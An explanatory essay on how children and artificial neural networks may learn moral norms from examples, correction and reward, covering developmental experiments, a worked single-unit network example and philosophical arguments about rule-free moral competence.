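# How children and neural networks learn moral norms from examples and feedback

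## The argument that morality can be learned without rules

Moral learning is the process by which a person comes to tell right from wrong and to act on the difference. Developmental psychologists study it in children. Philosophers have argued for much longer about whether it gives the learner a set of rules, such as "do not steal", or something closer to a skill, like reading faces or playing the piano. The dispute now extends to artificial neural networks, which are systems of simple connected units that learn by adjusting the strengths of their connections. Some philosophers hold that people acquire their moral sense in much the same way. If they are right, a machine could perhaps acquire one too.

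A norm here means a standard of conduct that members of a group hold one another to, whether or not anyone has stated it. Norms govern queues and table manners as well as violence. A moral norm is one that people treat as binding even when an authority permits breaking it. Talking in class becomes acceptable if a teacher allows it, but most people think hitting is wrong even if a teacher allows it.

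A small child protests when another child grabs the truck she is playing with, even if nobody has ever told her "do not take what another is using". Blake and Harris (2009), reviewing observational studies, report that six-month-old infants do not fight over toys, although when two of them touch the same toy, the one who had it first tends to keep it. By nine months, infants protest when a peer takes an object from them or is about to. Between 18 months and seven years, children tend to win disputes over toys that they held first. Blake and Harris suggest that children may learn about the first possessor's right from what happens in these disputes.

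Evidence that a child has learned a norm has to come from cases in which the child has nothing to lose, because an infant who cries at losing a toy may only want it back. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016), three-year-olds watched an adult pull scraps out of a rubbish bag and do something arbitrary with them, such as dragging a piece of bark along with a hooked branch. A puppet then moved the bark in another way. Some of the children objected, although nobody had told them there was a right way to move it. They objected more often when the adult's action had looked deliberate than when it had looked accidental. Wolf, Iva and colleagues (2026) found that children of about the same age also defend norms they have made up themselves.

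In *Young children's protest*, Brandl, Esken and colleagues conclude that protest alone does not show that a child understands a norm. They point out that a child who objects when someone breaks the rule of a game may be reacting to disobedience, to a player's inability to follow the rule, or to a mismatch between what somebody announced and what then happened.

### The argument in five steps

The argument that morality can be learned without rules starts from the premise that children pick up norms without hearing them stated.

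1. Children acquire moral competence mainly from examples and feedback.
2. The neural processing behind this competence is sub-symbolic: it runs through many graded units, none of which need stand for a whole concept or rule.
3. So moral competence needs no symbolic rules.
4. Artificial neural networks learn by the same general kind of process.
5. So artificial neural networks can acquire moral competence, and can extend norms to new cases as people do.

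The philosopher Paul Churchland (1998) defends something close to the first four steps in *Toward a Cognitive Neurobiology of the Moral Virtues*. He describes moral knowledge as a set of skills stored in the connections between neurons, and moral judgement as the comparison of a new situation with typical ones. He is concerned there with human brains and uses artificial networks as models of them. Another philosopher, Peter Railton (2020), treats the step to machines as an open question in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*. He asks whether an artificial system could have a robust and reliable capacity to detect the ethically relevant features of a situation and respond to them appropriately.

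Railton's phrase is close to what "moral competence" means in the five steps: giving morally fitting judgements or actions *because of* the morally relevant features of the case. A machine that had memorised ten thousand correct verdicts would judge all of those cases fittingly but would have no competence in this sense. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) draws the same distinction between moral performance (producing acceptable outputs) and moral competence (producing them for morally appropriate reasons). It takes the distinction from Haas and colleagues, who warn that a system may imitate the surface of moral reasoning with nothing stable underneath.

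Some people mean much more by moral competence. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the term can be reserved for agents capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and current language models (large neural networks trained to predict text) lack moral competence in that sense. Step 5 would then fail for present systems, whatever judgements they made. The argument is more interesting if moral competence is understood in a less demanding sense, as depending on what a system responds to and how well it generalises, that is, applies what it learned from some cases to new ones.

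### How a network learns from labelled cases

The smallest possible network shows what "learning from examples" amounts to in a machine. It has a single unit with two inputs, "harm" and "consent". Each input is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The unit multiplies each input by a number, the weight of that connection, and adds the results to a constant, the bias:

total = (weight of harm × harm) + (weight of consent × consent) + bias

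If the total is above zero, the unit outputs "wrong"; otherwise it outputs "not wrong". A positive weight therefore pushes the unit towards "wrong" when its input is present, and a negative weight pushes it towards "not wrong". The bias sets how large the sum of the weighted inputs must be for the unit to output "wrong".

A trainer has four cases, each labelled wrong or not wrong. Somebody walks past a neighbour (no harm, no consent: not wrong). A child shoves another off a swing (harm, no consent: wrong). A girl lets a friend borrow her crayon (consent, no harm: not wrong). A tattooist hurts a willing customer (harm and consent: not wrong). The weights for harm and consent start at 0 and the bias at −1. In practice training adjusts the bias too, but here it stays fixed to keep the arithmetic short. The trainer shows the unit one case at a time and changes the weights only after a mistake.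 If the unit labels a wrong act "not wrong", the trainer adds 2 to the weight of every input that was present, and if it labels an innocent act "wrong", the trainer subtracts 2 from each of those weights.

On the first pass the unit gets the passer-by right, since the total is −1. It misses the shove, where the total is also −1, so the weight of harm rises to 2. The crayon gives −1 and needs no correction. The tattoo gives 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, which makes the unit output "wrong", so both weights drop by 2, harm to 0 and consent to −2. This correction has undone the lesson of the shove. On the second pass the unit duly misses the shove again, and the weight of harm goes back up to 2. From then on it makes no mistakes. The weights have settled at 2 and −2, with the bias at −1:

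| Case | Harm | Consent | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking past a neighbour | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | not wrong |
| Shoving a child off a swing | 1 | 0 | 2 + 0 − 1 = 1 | wrong |
| Borrowing a crayon with permission | 0 | 1 | 0 − 2 − 1 = −3 | not wrong |
| Tattooing a willing customer | 1 | 1 | 2 − 2 − 1 = −1 | not wrong |

These four cases are the only ones possible for such a unit, so training on all of them doesn't test whether it generalises. The trainer can test this by leaving one out. If the crayon is left out, training on the other three still ends at weights of 2 and −2, and the unit gives the right output for the crayon. If the tattoo is left out, the unit makes only one mistake in training, on the shove, and stops at a weight of 2 for harm and 0 for consent. For the tattoo it then computes 2 + 0 − 1 = 1 and incorrectly outputs "wrong". It didn't learn that consent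 matters because consent made no difference in any of its three training cases. Churchland describes the same fault in larger networks and in people, where a narrow or skewed set of training examples produces categories that misrepresent the social world and lead to failures.

Larger networks use the same ingredients but place layers of units between input and output, which lets them pick up patterns that no single unit can. For instance, no choice of weights and bias would make one unit output "wrong" exactly when one of two features is present without the other. Churchland, in *Rules* (2015), sketches a toy network for reading emotions from faces in which 4,096 input units each connect to 80 units in the next layer. That makes 327,680 weights, and he puts the number of connections in a human brain at more than 100 trillion. Nobody could set so many by hand, so repeated small corrections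 after errors have to set them.

### Three places where a rule can be

People disagree about whether the little unit has learned a rule because "rule" can mean three things. It can be a statement someone teaches the learner, a representation the learner uses internally to reach a verdict, or a description an observer uses to sum up what the learner does.

The trainer gave the unit four verdicts and a few corrections, but never stated the rule that harm without consent is wrong. An observer can still use that rule to summarise the unit's behaviour in every case in the table. The unit itself contains only two weights and a bias, with no stored sentence to look up.

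A conventional computer program containing the line "if there is harm and no consent, output *wrong*" produces the same four outputs. The same description fits it, but the mechanism differs because the program stores the rule and applies it step by step. Nobody could tell the two apart from their verdicts alone. This is a serious difficulty for anyone on either side of the debate who wants to infer a child's inner workings from behaviour. If a child protests at every grab and never at a fair exchange, the observer's rule fits the behaviour but doesn't show how the child reached those judgements.

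The unit is arguably too convenient an example. Its designer supplied inputs that already mean "harm" and "consent", so the weights 2 and −2 look like a rule written as numbers. In a network with thousands of units between input and output, a single weight seldom has such a clear meaning, and it is much harder to tell whether the network as a whole represents a rule. The unit also leaves out much of moral judgment, because someone else has already decided what counts as harm.

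People can also be unable to state a rule they were taught. Churchland recalls a United States congressman who went on television to defend the public display of the Ten Commandments as the foundation of morality, but could name only three when the host asked him to list them. Churchland grants that the man has a good character and infers that it cannot come from consulting a list in memory. That seems right, but the man may still have had rules in a less accessible form, since most people speak their first language grammatically without being able to state its grammar.

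### What each step depends on

Step 1, that children learn morality mainly from examples and feedback, depends heavily on the word "mainly", because adults also tell children a great deal. Schmidt and colleagues say that young children typically learn norms from adult instruction, but they offer their experiments as evidence that children also learn norms without it. The question is how much children infer from watching others, and what correction and explanation then add. Explanations fit the argument poorly, because a reason such as "she was still using it" is neither an example nor just a signal of error. Children may also have part of a norm before anyone teaches it. The psychologist Ori Friedman proposes in Science News' *Kids own up to ownership* that ideas of property may grow out of two- and three-year-olds' ideas about their own bodies, with parents mostly teaching when to set ownership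 aside.

Step 2 is about mechanism and depends on what "sub-symbolic" means and how much of the brain it describes. The move from step 2 to step 3 is the most disputable in the argument. No single transistor in a computer stands for a rule, yet the computer runs programs full of rules. Brains might likewise support rules at some level above the single neuron. So step 3 needs further evidence on whether children end up with rules, however they acquire them. Churchland looks beyond neurons for support, noting that chimpanzees have no language in which to state a rule, yet an adult will chide a juvenile that steals food from an infant and will even return the food. It is unclear whether this amounts to a moral norm or some other kind of norm. Philosophers also disagree on whether there are any true moral principles for a learner to find. If there are none, a learner without rules would be missing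 nothing, but it would be less clear what the examples have in common that anyone could learn.

Step 4 compares learning in brains and artificial networks. Churchland says both repeatedly adjust their connections in response to failure, though he calls the artificial methods a "poor and pale reflection" of the biological ones. How alike the two need to be depends on how people use networks in practice, including whether they train them on demonstrations, stated rules or reasons. Language models make the comparison harder. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) suggests that they may already have acquired a good deal of moral judgement from learning to predict text, but human text is full of stated rules. Whatever these models show about the mechanism of learning, they have not learned morality without being taught rules.

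Step 5 can partly be tested by experiment. In the *2022 Annual Uehiro Lectures in Practical Ethics (Lecture 3)*, Railton asked whether the methods that had succeeded at games, images and translation might also identify moral issues in situations. Researchers have since begun to test this. *NormGym* (2026) requires AI agents to infer and follow unstated norms, and current models still fall well short. Better scores would not show that the learned verdicts are correct, because a network that learns from a community's verdicts will also learn the community's mistakes. The trainer in the example above assumed that the four labels were correct.

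## How children infer a norm from what others do

The trainer in the four-case example labelled each act "wrong" or "not wrong". A child watching other people seldom gets such labels. If she sees a man carry his empty cup to a bin, she may learn that people around here put their cups in bins. She may also conclude that they ought to, although nothing he does shows this. And she has to work out whether this applies to everyone, only adults, or only people in this park.

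Psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which are what most members of a group do, from injunctive norms, which are what most members think one should do. Turner, Nielsen and Collier-Baker (2014), in *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children*, give the example of a cinema where most people may drop litter even though the group thinks littering is wrong. Only injunctive norms are standards that people hold one another to, and they are the kind that matters here. A descriptive norm can be a mere habit, so a child who has learned that people do something has not yet learned an injunctive norm. Children also pay attention to whom a norm applies to. Butler, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) note that from about the age of three, children enforce norms selectively, depending on the kind of norm and who has broken it.

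### What infants bring to the examples

Children would have less to learn from examples if they already favoured good behaviour as infants. In 2007 Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom reported that infants too young to talk, after seeing one character help a climber up a hill and another hinder it, preferred the helper. Many people took this as a sign that moral evaluation begins before moral learning.

Other laboratories have had trouble repeating the result. *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020) tested 32 infants aged 14 to 16 months, with detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure. Sixteen of them reached for the helper, the number expected by chance. *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers*, a larger study by the ManyBabies consortium of infant laboratories, tested 1,018 infants between five and a half and ten and a half months old in 37 laboratories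 on five continents, and included 567 of them in the analysis. Of these infants, 49.34% preferred the helper. In a comparison condition, where the characters pushed an inanimate object, 55.85% preferred the one that pushed it up the hill.

The preference may still exist under other conditions. Infants did favour helpers in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, which used a scene with a ball instead of the hill and measured where infants looked rather than what they reached for. The researchers suggest that the effect may be larger in the ball scene and that looking may be a less noisy measure than reaching. Both suggestions are reasonable, but further experiments are needed to show whether they explain the difference. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, which looks back on ten years of ManyBabies projects, concludes that some infant findings replicate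 and others do not, and that larger samples alone cannot fix weaknesses in the methods.

There is somewhat better evidence that two-year-olds care about others. *The emergence of human prosociality* (Jensen, Vaish and Schmidt, 2014) describes an experiment in which the widening of children's pupils indicated that they wanted to see a person get help, whether or not they gave it themselves. Even a firm preference for helpers would not be a norm, because an infant can like a helpful character, as it likes sweet food, without thinking that others ought to be helpful.

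A norm involves a connection between what people do and how others respond. *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms* (Köster and Hepach, 2024) tested whether 11-month-olds understand this connection. The infants watched animated stories in which one character did something arbitrary, such as knocking two balls together, and a second character did the same and got a friendly response. A third character then either copied them or did something else, such as throwing the balls in the air. The first two either looked happy and moved towards the third character, or looked angry and turned away.

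Pupils widen with surprise, and the infants' pupils widened more when the pair rejected a character that had copied them, or welcomed one that had not, than when the pair did the opposite. Neither the new action nor the angry faces had this effect alone, so the infants seem to have responded to the combination of action and reaction. Köster and Hepach had also predicted that infants would look longer at the surprising endings, but the infants did not. The study tested about 30 infants, and its result has moderate statistical strength (p = 0.019). Given what happened to the hill experiment, it would be good for other laboratories to repeat this one.

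Köster and Hepach acknowledge that the infants may have understood only a descriptive fact, that those who act like the others get a warm welcome. They favour the view that infants implicitly understand norms before they can speak. The descriptive reading seems safer, because an infant could learn that copying brings smiles in the same way as it learns that a dropped spoon makes a noise.

### A norm from a single action

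Some children begin to correct others at 18 months. In *Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Correct Non-Conforming Actions by Others* (Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2019), infants learned a simple game-like action from an adult and then corrected someone who did it differently. But they were correcting a partner in a shared activity, and a toddler may object to a partner changing the game even if the toddler has no idea that there is a right way to play it.

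By the age of three, children correct people in games they are not playing themselves. In an experiment by Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), an adult performed a new action, named it ("This is daxing") and told the child that this was how it was done. When a puppet later did it differently, children protested. These children had been taught a rule, but later experiments removed the teaching bit by bit. *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language* dropped all talk of right and wrong ways, and varied whether the adult was visibly teaching and whether she treated the action as familiar.

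Schmidt and colleagues first tested 48 children aged 36 to 40 months with a mixture of purpose-made tools and natural objects, then repeated the procedure using only junk in the rubbish-bag experiment described earlier. Some children saw an adult turn to them, say "Look!" and perform the action. Others happened to see a stranger at a nearby table do it, either deliberately, as if she had just thought of it, or by accident, with an "Oops!" The puppet slept through the demonstration, then woke up and achieved much the same result by different means. For instance, it moved a broken snail shell forward by laying a piece of wood on top of it instead of pushing it from behind.

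The researchers counted a child as protesting if the child said "You should not do it this way!" or "Not like this!", showed the puppet the original action, or told the experimenter "He does it differently!" Only the first remark clearly states a norm, and the last could simply describe what the puppet did. The score combines all these responses, so it doesn't directly measure how many children thought the puppet had done something wrong.

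The researchers also excluded three children from the first experiment who had neither helped nor corrected the puppet during a warm-up game, so the results describe children who were willing to speak up. Excluding them cannot explain why children protested more after a deliberate action than after an accidental one, because all the groups had the same warm-up.

### From conduct shown to conduct not shown

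A child gives up nothing by insisting on the right way to push a snail shell, but sharing means giving something away. Psychologists often study sharing with the Dictator Game, in which a player receives some coins or sweets and decides how much to give to somebody else. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (Schroeder, Darling and Blake, 2025) describes a study in which House and colleagues used the game with children aged four to fifteen in six societies. Each child first watched a video of a local adult. In all six societies, children who heard the adult call the generous choice right and the selfish one wrong chose generously more often than children who heard that both were fine. The effect emerged between the ages of six and eight and grew stronger afterwards, and by ten the children behaved much like the adults around them.

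House and colleagues told the children the norm. In other experiments that Schroeder and colleagues review, children aged four to eight only saw people follow it. They gave more after watching two or three people give, but not after watching one person give several times. A single example was enough for a norm about a snail shell, but apparently not for one that required children to give something up.

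Schroeder and colleagues tested whether children could generalise beyond the behaviour they had seen. The 99 participants, aged nine to eleven and from the Boston area, took part on a computer at home. They first answered questions about their own neighbourhood and divided 13 quarters, which cannot be split equally, between themselves and an unnamed child who lived there. They then took a slideshow tour of "Neighborhood X". Fifty children saw eleven scenes of considerate behaviour, such as a boy throwing his chewing gum in a bin, a girl waiting her turn for the slide and a woman returning money another woman had dropped. The other 49 saw the same actors stick the gum on a bench, jump the queue and pocket the money.

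After the tour, the children judged how many people in Neighborhood X would do each of five things. The slides had shown something similar to littering and keeping a library book forever, but nothing similar to recycling, helping an elderly neighbour with her shopping, or keeping a parcel meant for another household. Finally, the children divided another 13 quarters with a child from Neighborhood X.

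Children who had seen the slideshow of bad behaviour expected about half the residents to do the bad things on the list and only a minority to do the good ones. Children who had seen the good behaviour rated Neighborhood X slightly above their own. The gap between the groups remained when the researchers counted only the three kinds of conduct that had not appeared in the slides.

The children's own giving also changed slightly, with a median gift of five quarters after the antisocial tour and six after the prosocial tour. The prosocial tour did not make children more generous than they had been at home, but most had already given away about half, which left little room for an increase. Children whose view of the neighbours differed more between the two places tended to change their gifts more, and this difference accounted for 17% of the variation in the change. The antisocial slides also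 made children sadder, and sadder children gave less, but expectations about the neighbours still predicted giving after controlling for mood.

The children treated what they had learned about Neighborhood X as true of that place and did not apply it to other settings. At the end, the experimenters asked for help with a tedious task. How much a child helped depended on how she saw her own neighbourhood and had no clear connection with Neighborhood X.

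The children did extend what they saw to new cases, but they may have learned only a coarse rule. Each slideshow showed either all considerate or all inconsiderate behavior, so they could have answered every question from a general impression of whether people there are considerate. They had no chance to learn a more specific pattern, such as that the residents drop litter but return lost money. The little network was limited in the same way, because none of its examples was a case in which consent made a difference.

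Schroeder and colleagues also asked the children, before and after the tour, how acceptable they found each of the five things. These answers did not change. A child could learn within minutes that people in Neighborhood X behave badly, give less to a child who lives there, and still think littering is wrong. The measure was rather insensitive, because from the start almost all the answers were close to the approving end for good conduct and the disapproving end for bad conduct. The researchers also didn't ask whether things like littering were acceptable *in Neighborhood X*, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the children thought its residents had different standards or were failing to keep the usual ones.

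It is also unclear why the children gave less. They may have been following a local norm, but Schroeder and colleagues note that they may have seen the recipient as an outsider, or wanted to punish a child they expected to behave badly. Earlier studies make the punishment explanation somewhat less likely, since people are less inclined to punish a stingy player when both that player and the victim belong to another group, but the researchers do not claim to have ruled it out.

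### Copying, expecting and grasping an "ought"

A sceptic can accept all these findings but still deny that children have learned any norms. On this view, children notice regularities, expect them to continue and copy what most people do. A child who corrects a puppet would be reacting to a surprise, and a child who gives less in Neighborhood X would be copying the people who live there.

The experiment by Turner and colleagues gives the sceptic some support. They showed 33 children of about three a video of four adults who took a toy out of a container in a slow, roundabout way and a fifth who used a quicker method. The four then reacted to the fifth with approval, disapproval or indifference, depending on the version of the video. Children preferred to copy the majority whatever the reaction, though the reactions should have made a difference if children cared about what the group thought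 right.

However, each condition had only eleven children, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The children also had a practical reason to follow the majority, because they wanted the toy and four people had shown them a method that worked. Other evidence suggests that young children do sometimes use other people's reactions. In an experiment by Repacholi and Meltzoff, which Turner and colleagues describe, 18-month-olds copied an action less often after another adult had reacted to it angrily, provided that the angry adult could see them.

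Children's protests are harder to explain if children have learned only what to expect from others, because a failed expectation accounts for surprise but not for telling someone they are wrong. *Young children enforce social norms* stresses that preschool children often correct others in general terms, as in "That's not how it's done!", and that self-interest does not easily explain this. The paper suggests it is more likely that children increasingly identify with their group and want to preserve its ways of doing things.

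Children's protests are hard to interpret because the same behaviour can have several motives. Jensen and colleagues give the example of someone carrying a traveller's suitcase off a train, who may want to help, steal the suitcase or arrange a date. The comparison between deliberate and accidental actions rules out some explanations of the protests. The adult's movement and its result were the same in both cases, so children who simply copied movements should have protested equally often. But children who only form expectations would also have good reason to ignore an accident, because it is a poor guide to what people will do next time. The stronger evidence that children infer an "ought" is that they correct others, along with the words they use.

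In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021) invited 104 children aged three and a half to help set up a tea party. The children chose the items they liked, then heard someone recommend different ones, either as what one uses at a tea party or as what that person liked. They gave up their own choice more often when the recommendation was a norm, even when it came from another child, which suggests that they weren't just deferring to adults. The study shows that children distinguish norms from preferences and give norms more weight, but not that they can infer a norm from an example, because they heard the norm in words.

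Older children seem to make a similar distinction about themselves. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* (Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which German six- to nine-year-olds were more likely to share when told to share as they thought they ought to than when told to share as they wished. This difference suggests that the children had a sense of what they ought to do that was separate from their expectations and preferences.

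From about three, children seem to take some of what they see as how things ought to be done. The best evidence for this comes from arbitrary actions with sticks and scraps, which are not moral matters. A moral norm applies even when an authority permits breaking it, and these experiments did not test whether children would still object to the puppet if the adult had allowed it to do as it liked. In Neighborhood X, which involved conduct closer to morality, examples changed what children expected and did, but not their own judgements of right and wrong. Perhaps children readily accept an action as the right way to do something when they have no opinion about it yet, whereas a ten-year-old already has firm opinions about litter. Eleven slides are also very little exposure compared with a childhood. Either way, these experiments give less direct support than they may seem to for the first step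 of the argument, that children learn morality mainly from examples and feedback.

### Watching and being told in two Congolese communities

How much children rely on examples also varies with where they grow up. Lew-Levy and colleagues worked in two villages in the Republic of the Congo, where BaYaka foragers and Bandongo fisher-farmers live side by side. Among the BaYaka, anyone who has food ought to share it, and others have a right to ask for some. Bandongo families treat resources as their own property, though they have obligations to particular relatives. They barter with or sell to other families and keep track of debts. The two groups also share with each other, often through long-standing ties between families.

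The researchers asked 66 adults how they had learned to share, both within their own group and with the other one:

| How adults said they had learned | Bandongo, own group | Bandongo, other group | BaYaka, own group | BaYaka, other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 22 of 35 | 15 of 35 | 4 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Observation or imitation | 8 of 35 | 12 of 35 | 24 of 31 | 22 of 31 |
| By themselves | 5 of 35 | 8 of 35 | 2 of 31 | 1 of 31 |
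| Play, or no answer | 0 of 35 | 0 of 35 | 1 of 31 | 5 of 31 |

Lew-Levy and colleagues suggest that the Bandongo norms need more explaining because they depend on who the other person is and what happened before. A child can see her mother give away a fish but can't see the debt it repays. BaYaka households are also more crowded and closer together, so their children see more sharing. If this is right, examples teach simple, visible norms well, and explanation becomes more useful as a norm has more conditions.

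The figures come from adults' memories of childhood, and people may remember being lectured about sharing better than the many meals they saw shared. They may also forget teaching that was part of daily life. No BaYaka adult mentioned learning to share by doing errands, yet the researchers had seen children carrying plates of food to other households every evening. A child on such an errand takes part in sharing as well as watching it, without anyone needing to tell her a rule.

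Lew-Levy and colleagues had also expected children to share like adults within their own group earlier than with the other group. They tested this with 179 children and adults, using a version of the Dictator Game in which players either kept two sweets or gave one away. They found no such difference and concluded that children acquire the norms for sharing with both groups by middle childhood. The game provides little support for any particular age, because the estimated chance of sharing was about the same for the youngest children (42%) as for adults (36% to 45%). Estimates of when children reach the adult pattern range from about five years old to about twenty. The researchers also doubt that giving sweets to anonymous strangers reflects how people there share with neighbours they know.

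The interviews also show how examples combine with other kinds of teaching. One Bandongo woman remembered cooking a meal as a girl and eating all of it herself. Her father found her and told her she should give some to others, even if only a little. Afterwards she realised that if she didn't share, nobody would share with her. The researchers present this as instruction, although she reached that conclusion on her own.

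## How correction and explanation make a norm the child's own

Once the Bandongo girl had her own reason to share, her father no longer needed to remind her, but she might still eat alone when she was sure nobody would find out. Internalisation, as psychologists use the term, is a bigger change. A person who first followed a norm because of others comes to follow it for its own sake, even when nobody is watching.

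Children also behave well for other reasons. Suppose a girl leaves her brother's slice of cake alone. She may be afraid that someone will catch her, or she may be obeying her father, who told her not to touch it. Leaving her brother's food alone may also have become a habit, which she keeps up whether or not it still has a point. Or she may think it would be wrong to take something that belongs to him. Nobody can tell these motives apart just by seeing that the cake is still there, but they lead to different behaviour when the situation changes:

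| Why she leaves the cake | Change in the situation | What she does if this is her only motive |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of being caught | Nobody could ever find out | Eats it |
| Obedience | Her father says she may have it, though her brother still wants it | Eats it |
| Habit | Her brother says she can have it | Leaves it |
| Internalised norm | Each of these changes in turn | Leaves it until her brother gives it up |

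These tests are less clear-cut in practice. Permission from an authority is a good test only for moral norms, because even someone who has fully internalised a convention may drop it when the authority does. A child may also accept a norm and still be unable to resist the cake. In *Kindergarten children's attachment security, inhibitory control, and the internalization of rules*, Heikamp, Trommsdorff and colleagues (2013) studied 82 German kindergarten children. Those who were better at holding back a response in a laboratory task also scored higher on internalisation, which the researchers measured by asking mothers about their children's self-regulation, concern at others' wrongdoing, confession and making amends.

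Psychologists can test what children do when they are alone. In a procedure from *Children’s representations of parents account for multifinality in outcomes of parental control*, an experimenter asked children aged four and a half to guess which stuffed animals were under some scarves. The children were told not to peek and to touch with only one fingertip. The experimenter then left each child alone for three minutes with the game, which was impossible to win without cheating. Coders scored every three-second segment for whether the child kept to the rules. A child who didn't peek may have internalised the rule, but may also have expected the experimenter to walk in at any moment.

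### Learning from reward and punishment

Psychologists and computer scientists describe learning from reward and punishment with a short formula:

new value = old value + rate × (outcome − old value)

The value is a number for how good or bad an act seems to the learner. The outcome is how good or bad the result was this time, and the rate, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the value. The difference in brackets is the prediction error, the amount by which the result was better or worse than expected.

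Suppose a boy has no feelings either way about hitting, so its value starts at 0. Each time he hits his sister his mother scolds him, which counts as −1. With a rate of 0.5, three scoldings change the value like this:

- 0 + 0.5 × (−1 − 0) = −0.5
- −0.5 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0.5) = −0.75
- −0.75 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0.75) = −0.875

Each scolding halves the remaining distance to −1. Cushman (2013) points out that this method lets a learner keep a kind of running average, weighted toward recent outcomes, without remembering each one.

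The boy now has an aversion to hitting, but the number −0.875 doesn't show why. The value would be the same whether his mother had scolded him for hurting his sister, for making a noise, or because she had slept badly. If she had scolded him just as often for using his left hand, he would have just as strong an aversion to that. The aversion can also outlast the scolding. If his mother stopped scolding him, hitting once more would bring the value back to about −0.44, but a boy who avoids hitting won't find out that she has stopped.

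Punishment can also teach the boy merely to avoid getting caught. Cushman stresses that learned values depend on context, so swinging a hammer can have a good value when the target is a nail and a bad one when it is a shin. If the boy's mother scolds him only when she is in the room, he can learn one value for hitting when she is there and another for when she isn't. But his sister cries in both cases. Blair and colleagues, whose theory Cushman describes, propose that people innately find signs of distress unpleasant, and so develop an aversion to acts that usually cause it, such as hitting and insulting. If they are right, the boy learns much of his aversion to hitting from his sister's distress.

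Adults continue to reward and punish each other. FeldmanHall, Son and Heffner (2018), in *Norms and the Flexibility of Moral Action*, argue that people probably learn norms such as fairness and cooperation in this way. In their example, the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. People often reject unfair offers, giving up their own share to punish the proposer. A proposer who then makes fairer offers may have learned to care about fairness, or only to make offers that people accept.

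### The value of an act and the value of its outcome

The formula attaches a value directly to an act. People can also decide by predicting what an act will lead to and judging how good or bad that would be. Cushman uses this distinction to explain moral judgement, as does *Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013). Learning is *model-free* if it relies on stored values of acts and *model-based* if it relies on predicted outcomes, because prediction needs a model of what causes what.

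Experiments with rats show the difference. Researchers train hungry rats to press a lever for food, let them eat their fill, and put them back with the lever. This is the same test for habit as the brother giving up his cake. Under some conditions the rats resume pressing, as one would expect if pressing had acquired a value of its own. Under other conditions they behave more as if they connect the lever with food they no longer want. Cushman concludes that rats, like people, have both kinds of mechanism.

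People can feel an aversion to an act even when they know it is harmless. In an experiment that Cushman describes, participants who knew that nobody would get hurt pretended to do harmful things, such as shooting the experimenter with a replica gun or hammering on a "leg" that was really a plastic pipe. Their blood vessels constricted, a sign of aversion, more than when they watched someone else do the same things or made similar harmless movements themselves. If they had only been reacting to an imagined injury, watching should have affected them just as much.

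This aversion seems to affect how people judge others. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) distinguish feelings about an act from feelings about its outcome. Cushman reports such studies, in which participants rated how upset they would feel if they stabbed a fellow actor with a stage knife, or if they saw a footballer break his leg. The more they disliked harmless acts like the stage stabbing, the more they tended to condemn harming one person to save several, even when two years passed between tasks. Their dislike of injuries predicted these judgements weakly at best.

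The distinction may also explain why most people would divert a runaway trolley from five workers onto a track where it will kill one, but few would push a man in front of it to save the five. Cushman suggests that, since childhood, pushing people has led to tears and punishment, whereas flipping switches usually has not. On this account, pushing has a negative value of its own, which conflicts with the prediction that it will save more lives. He makes the testable prediction that pushing someone with one's buttocks will seem less wrong than pushing with one's hands, because it is a less typical way of doing harm. If he is right, an aversion learned from punishment would generalise poorly to unusual ways of harming people.

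Predicting outcomes helps with unusual cases. Suppose the boy has never pinched anyone, so pinching still has a stored value of 0. He thinks there is a 0.9 probability that a pinch will hurt his sister, and he gives her pain a value of −1. The expected value of pinching is then 0.9 × −1 = −0.9, although nobody has scolded him for it. He can also make exceptions. If he is sure a play-fight won't hurt her, he has no reason to avoid it on her account.

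The two kinds of evaluation also affect each other. Crockett suggests that when parents warn a child about the consequences of hitting, the child can imagine them, and that this changes the stored value of hitting much as experiencing them would. Instruction could then make a child averse to acts they have never tried.

Cushman does not claim that reward learning explains all of morality. The aversion to incest between siblings seems to be partly innate. People also follow explicit prohibitions, such as those against lying or eating pork. They pass these prohibitions on in words and presumably often apply them deliberately, which is a problem for anyone who uses Cushman's account to argue that moral competence needs no rules.

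A stored value differs from an internalised norm in another way. A boy whose only objection to hitting is a value of −0.875 should be willing to hit someone for a reward worth 1. Yet Cushman observes in *From moral concern to moral constraint* that people often feel morality places an absolute constraint on them, even though the brain seems to handle moral decisions much like ordinary ones. The formula doesn't explain this feeling.

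### Attachment and conscience

The formula also doesn't explain why a scolding should matter to a child. The philosopher Patricia Churchland offers a partial answer in her book *Conscience*, which she discusses in the Undark interview *On Neuroscience and Morality*. She holds that mammals have evolved to form attachments, for which the hormone oxytocin is essential, and that attachment leads to other social behaviour, including learning local customs. In summarising the book, the interviewer adds that people constantly observe the consequences of their actions and adjust their behaviour. Together, these ideas suggest that approval from the people a child is attached to works as a reward and their disapproval as a punishment, and that conscience is the result of this learning.

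Patricia Churchland notes that other primates share food and respond to the suffering of their kin, and that hunter-gatherers have stable moral customs without studying philosophy. These observations support the idea that morality grows out of social life, but they are weaker evidence that it does so through reward learning. Psychopaths, who by her estimate make up about 1% of the population, are a more direct test. They feel no guilt or remorse and don't form strong attachments, as we would expect from her account. But Cushman reports that psychopaths also respond weakly to other people's distress and have trouble learning to avoid acts with bad results, even outside morality. Any of these differences could explain the lack of guilt.

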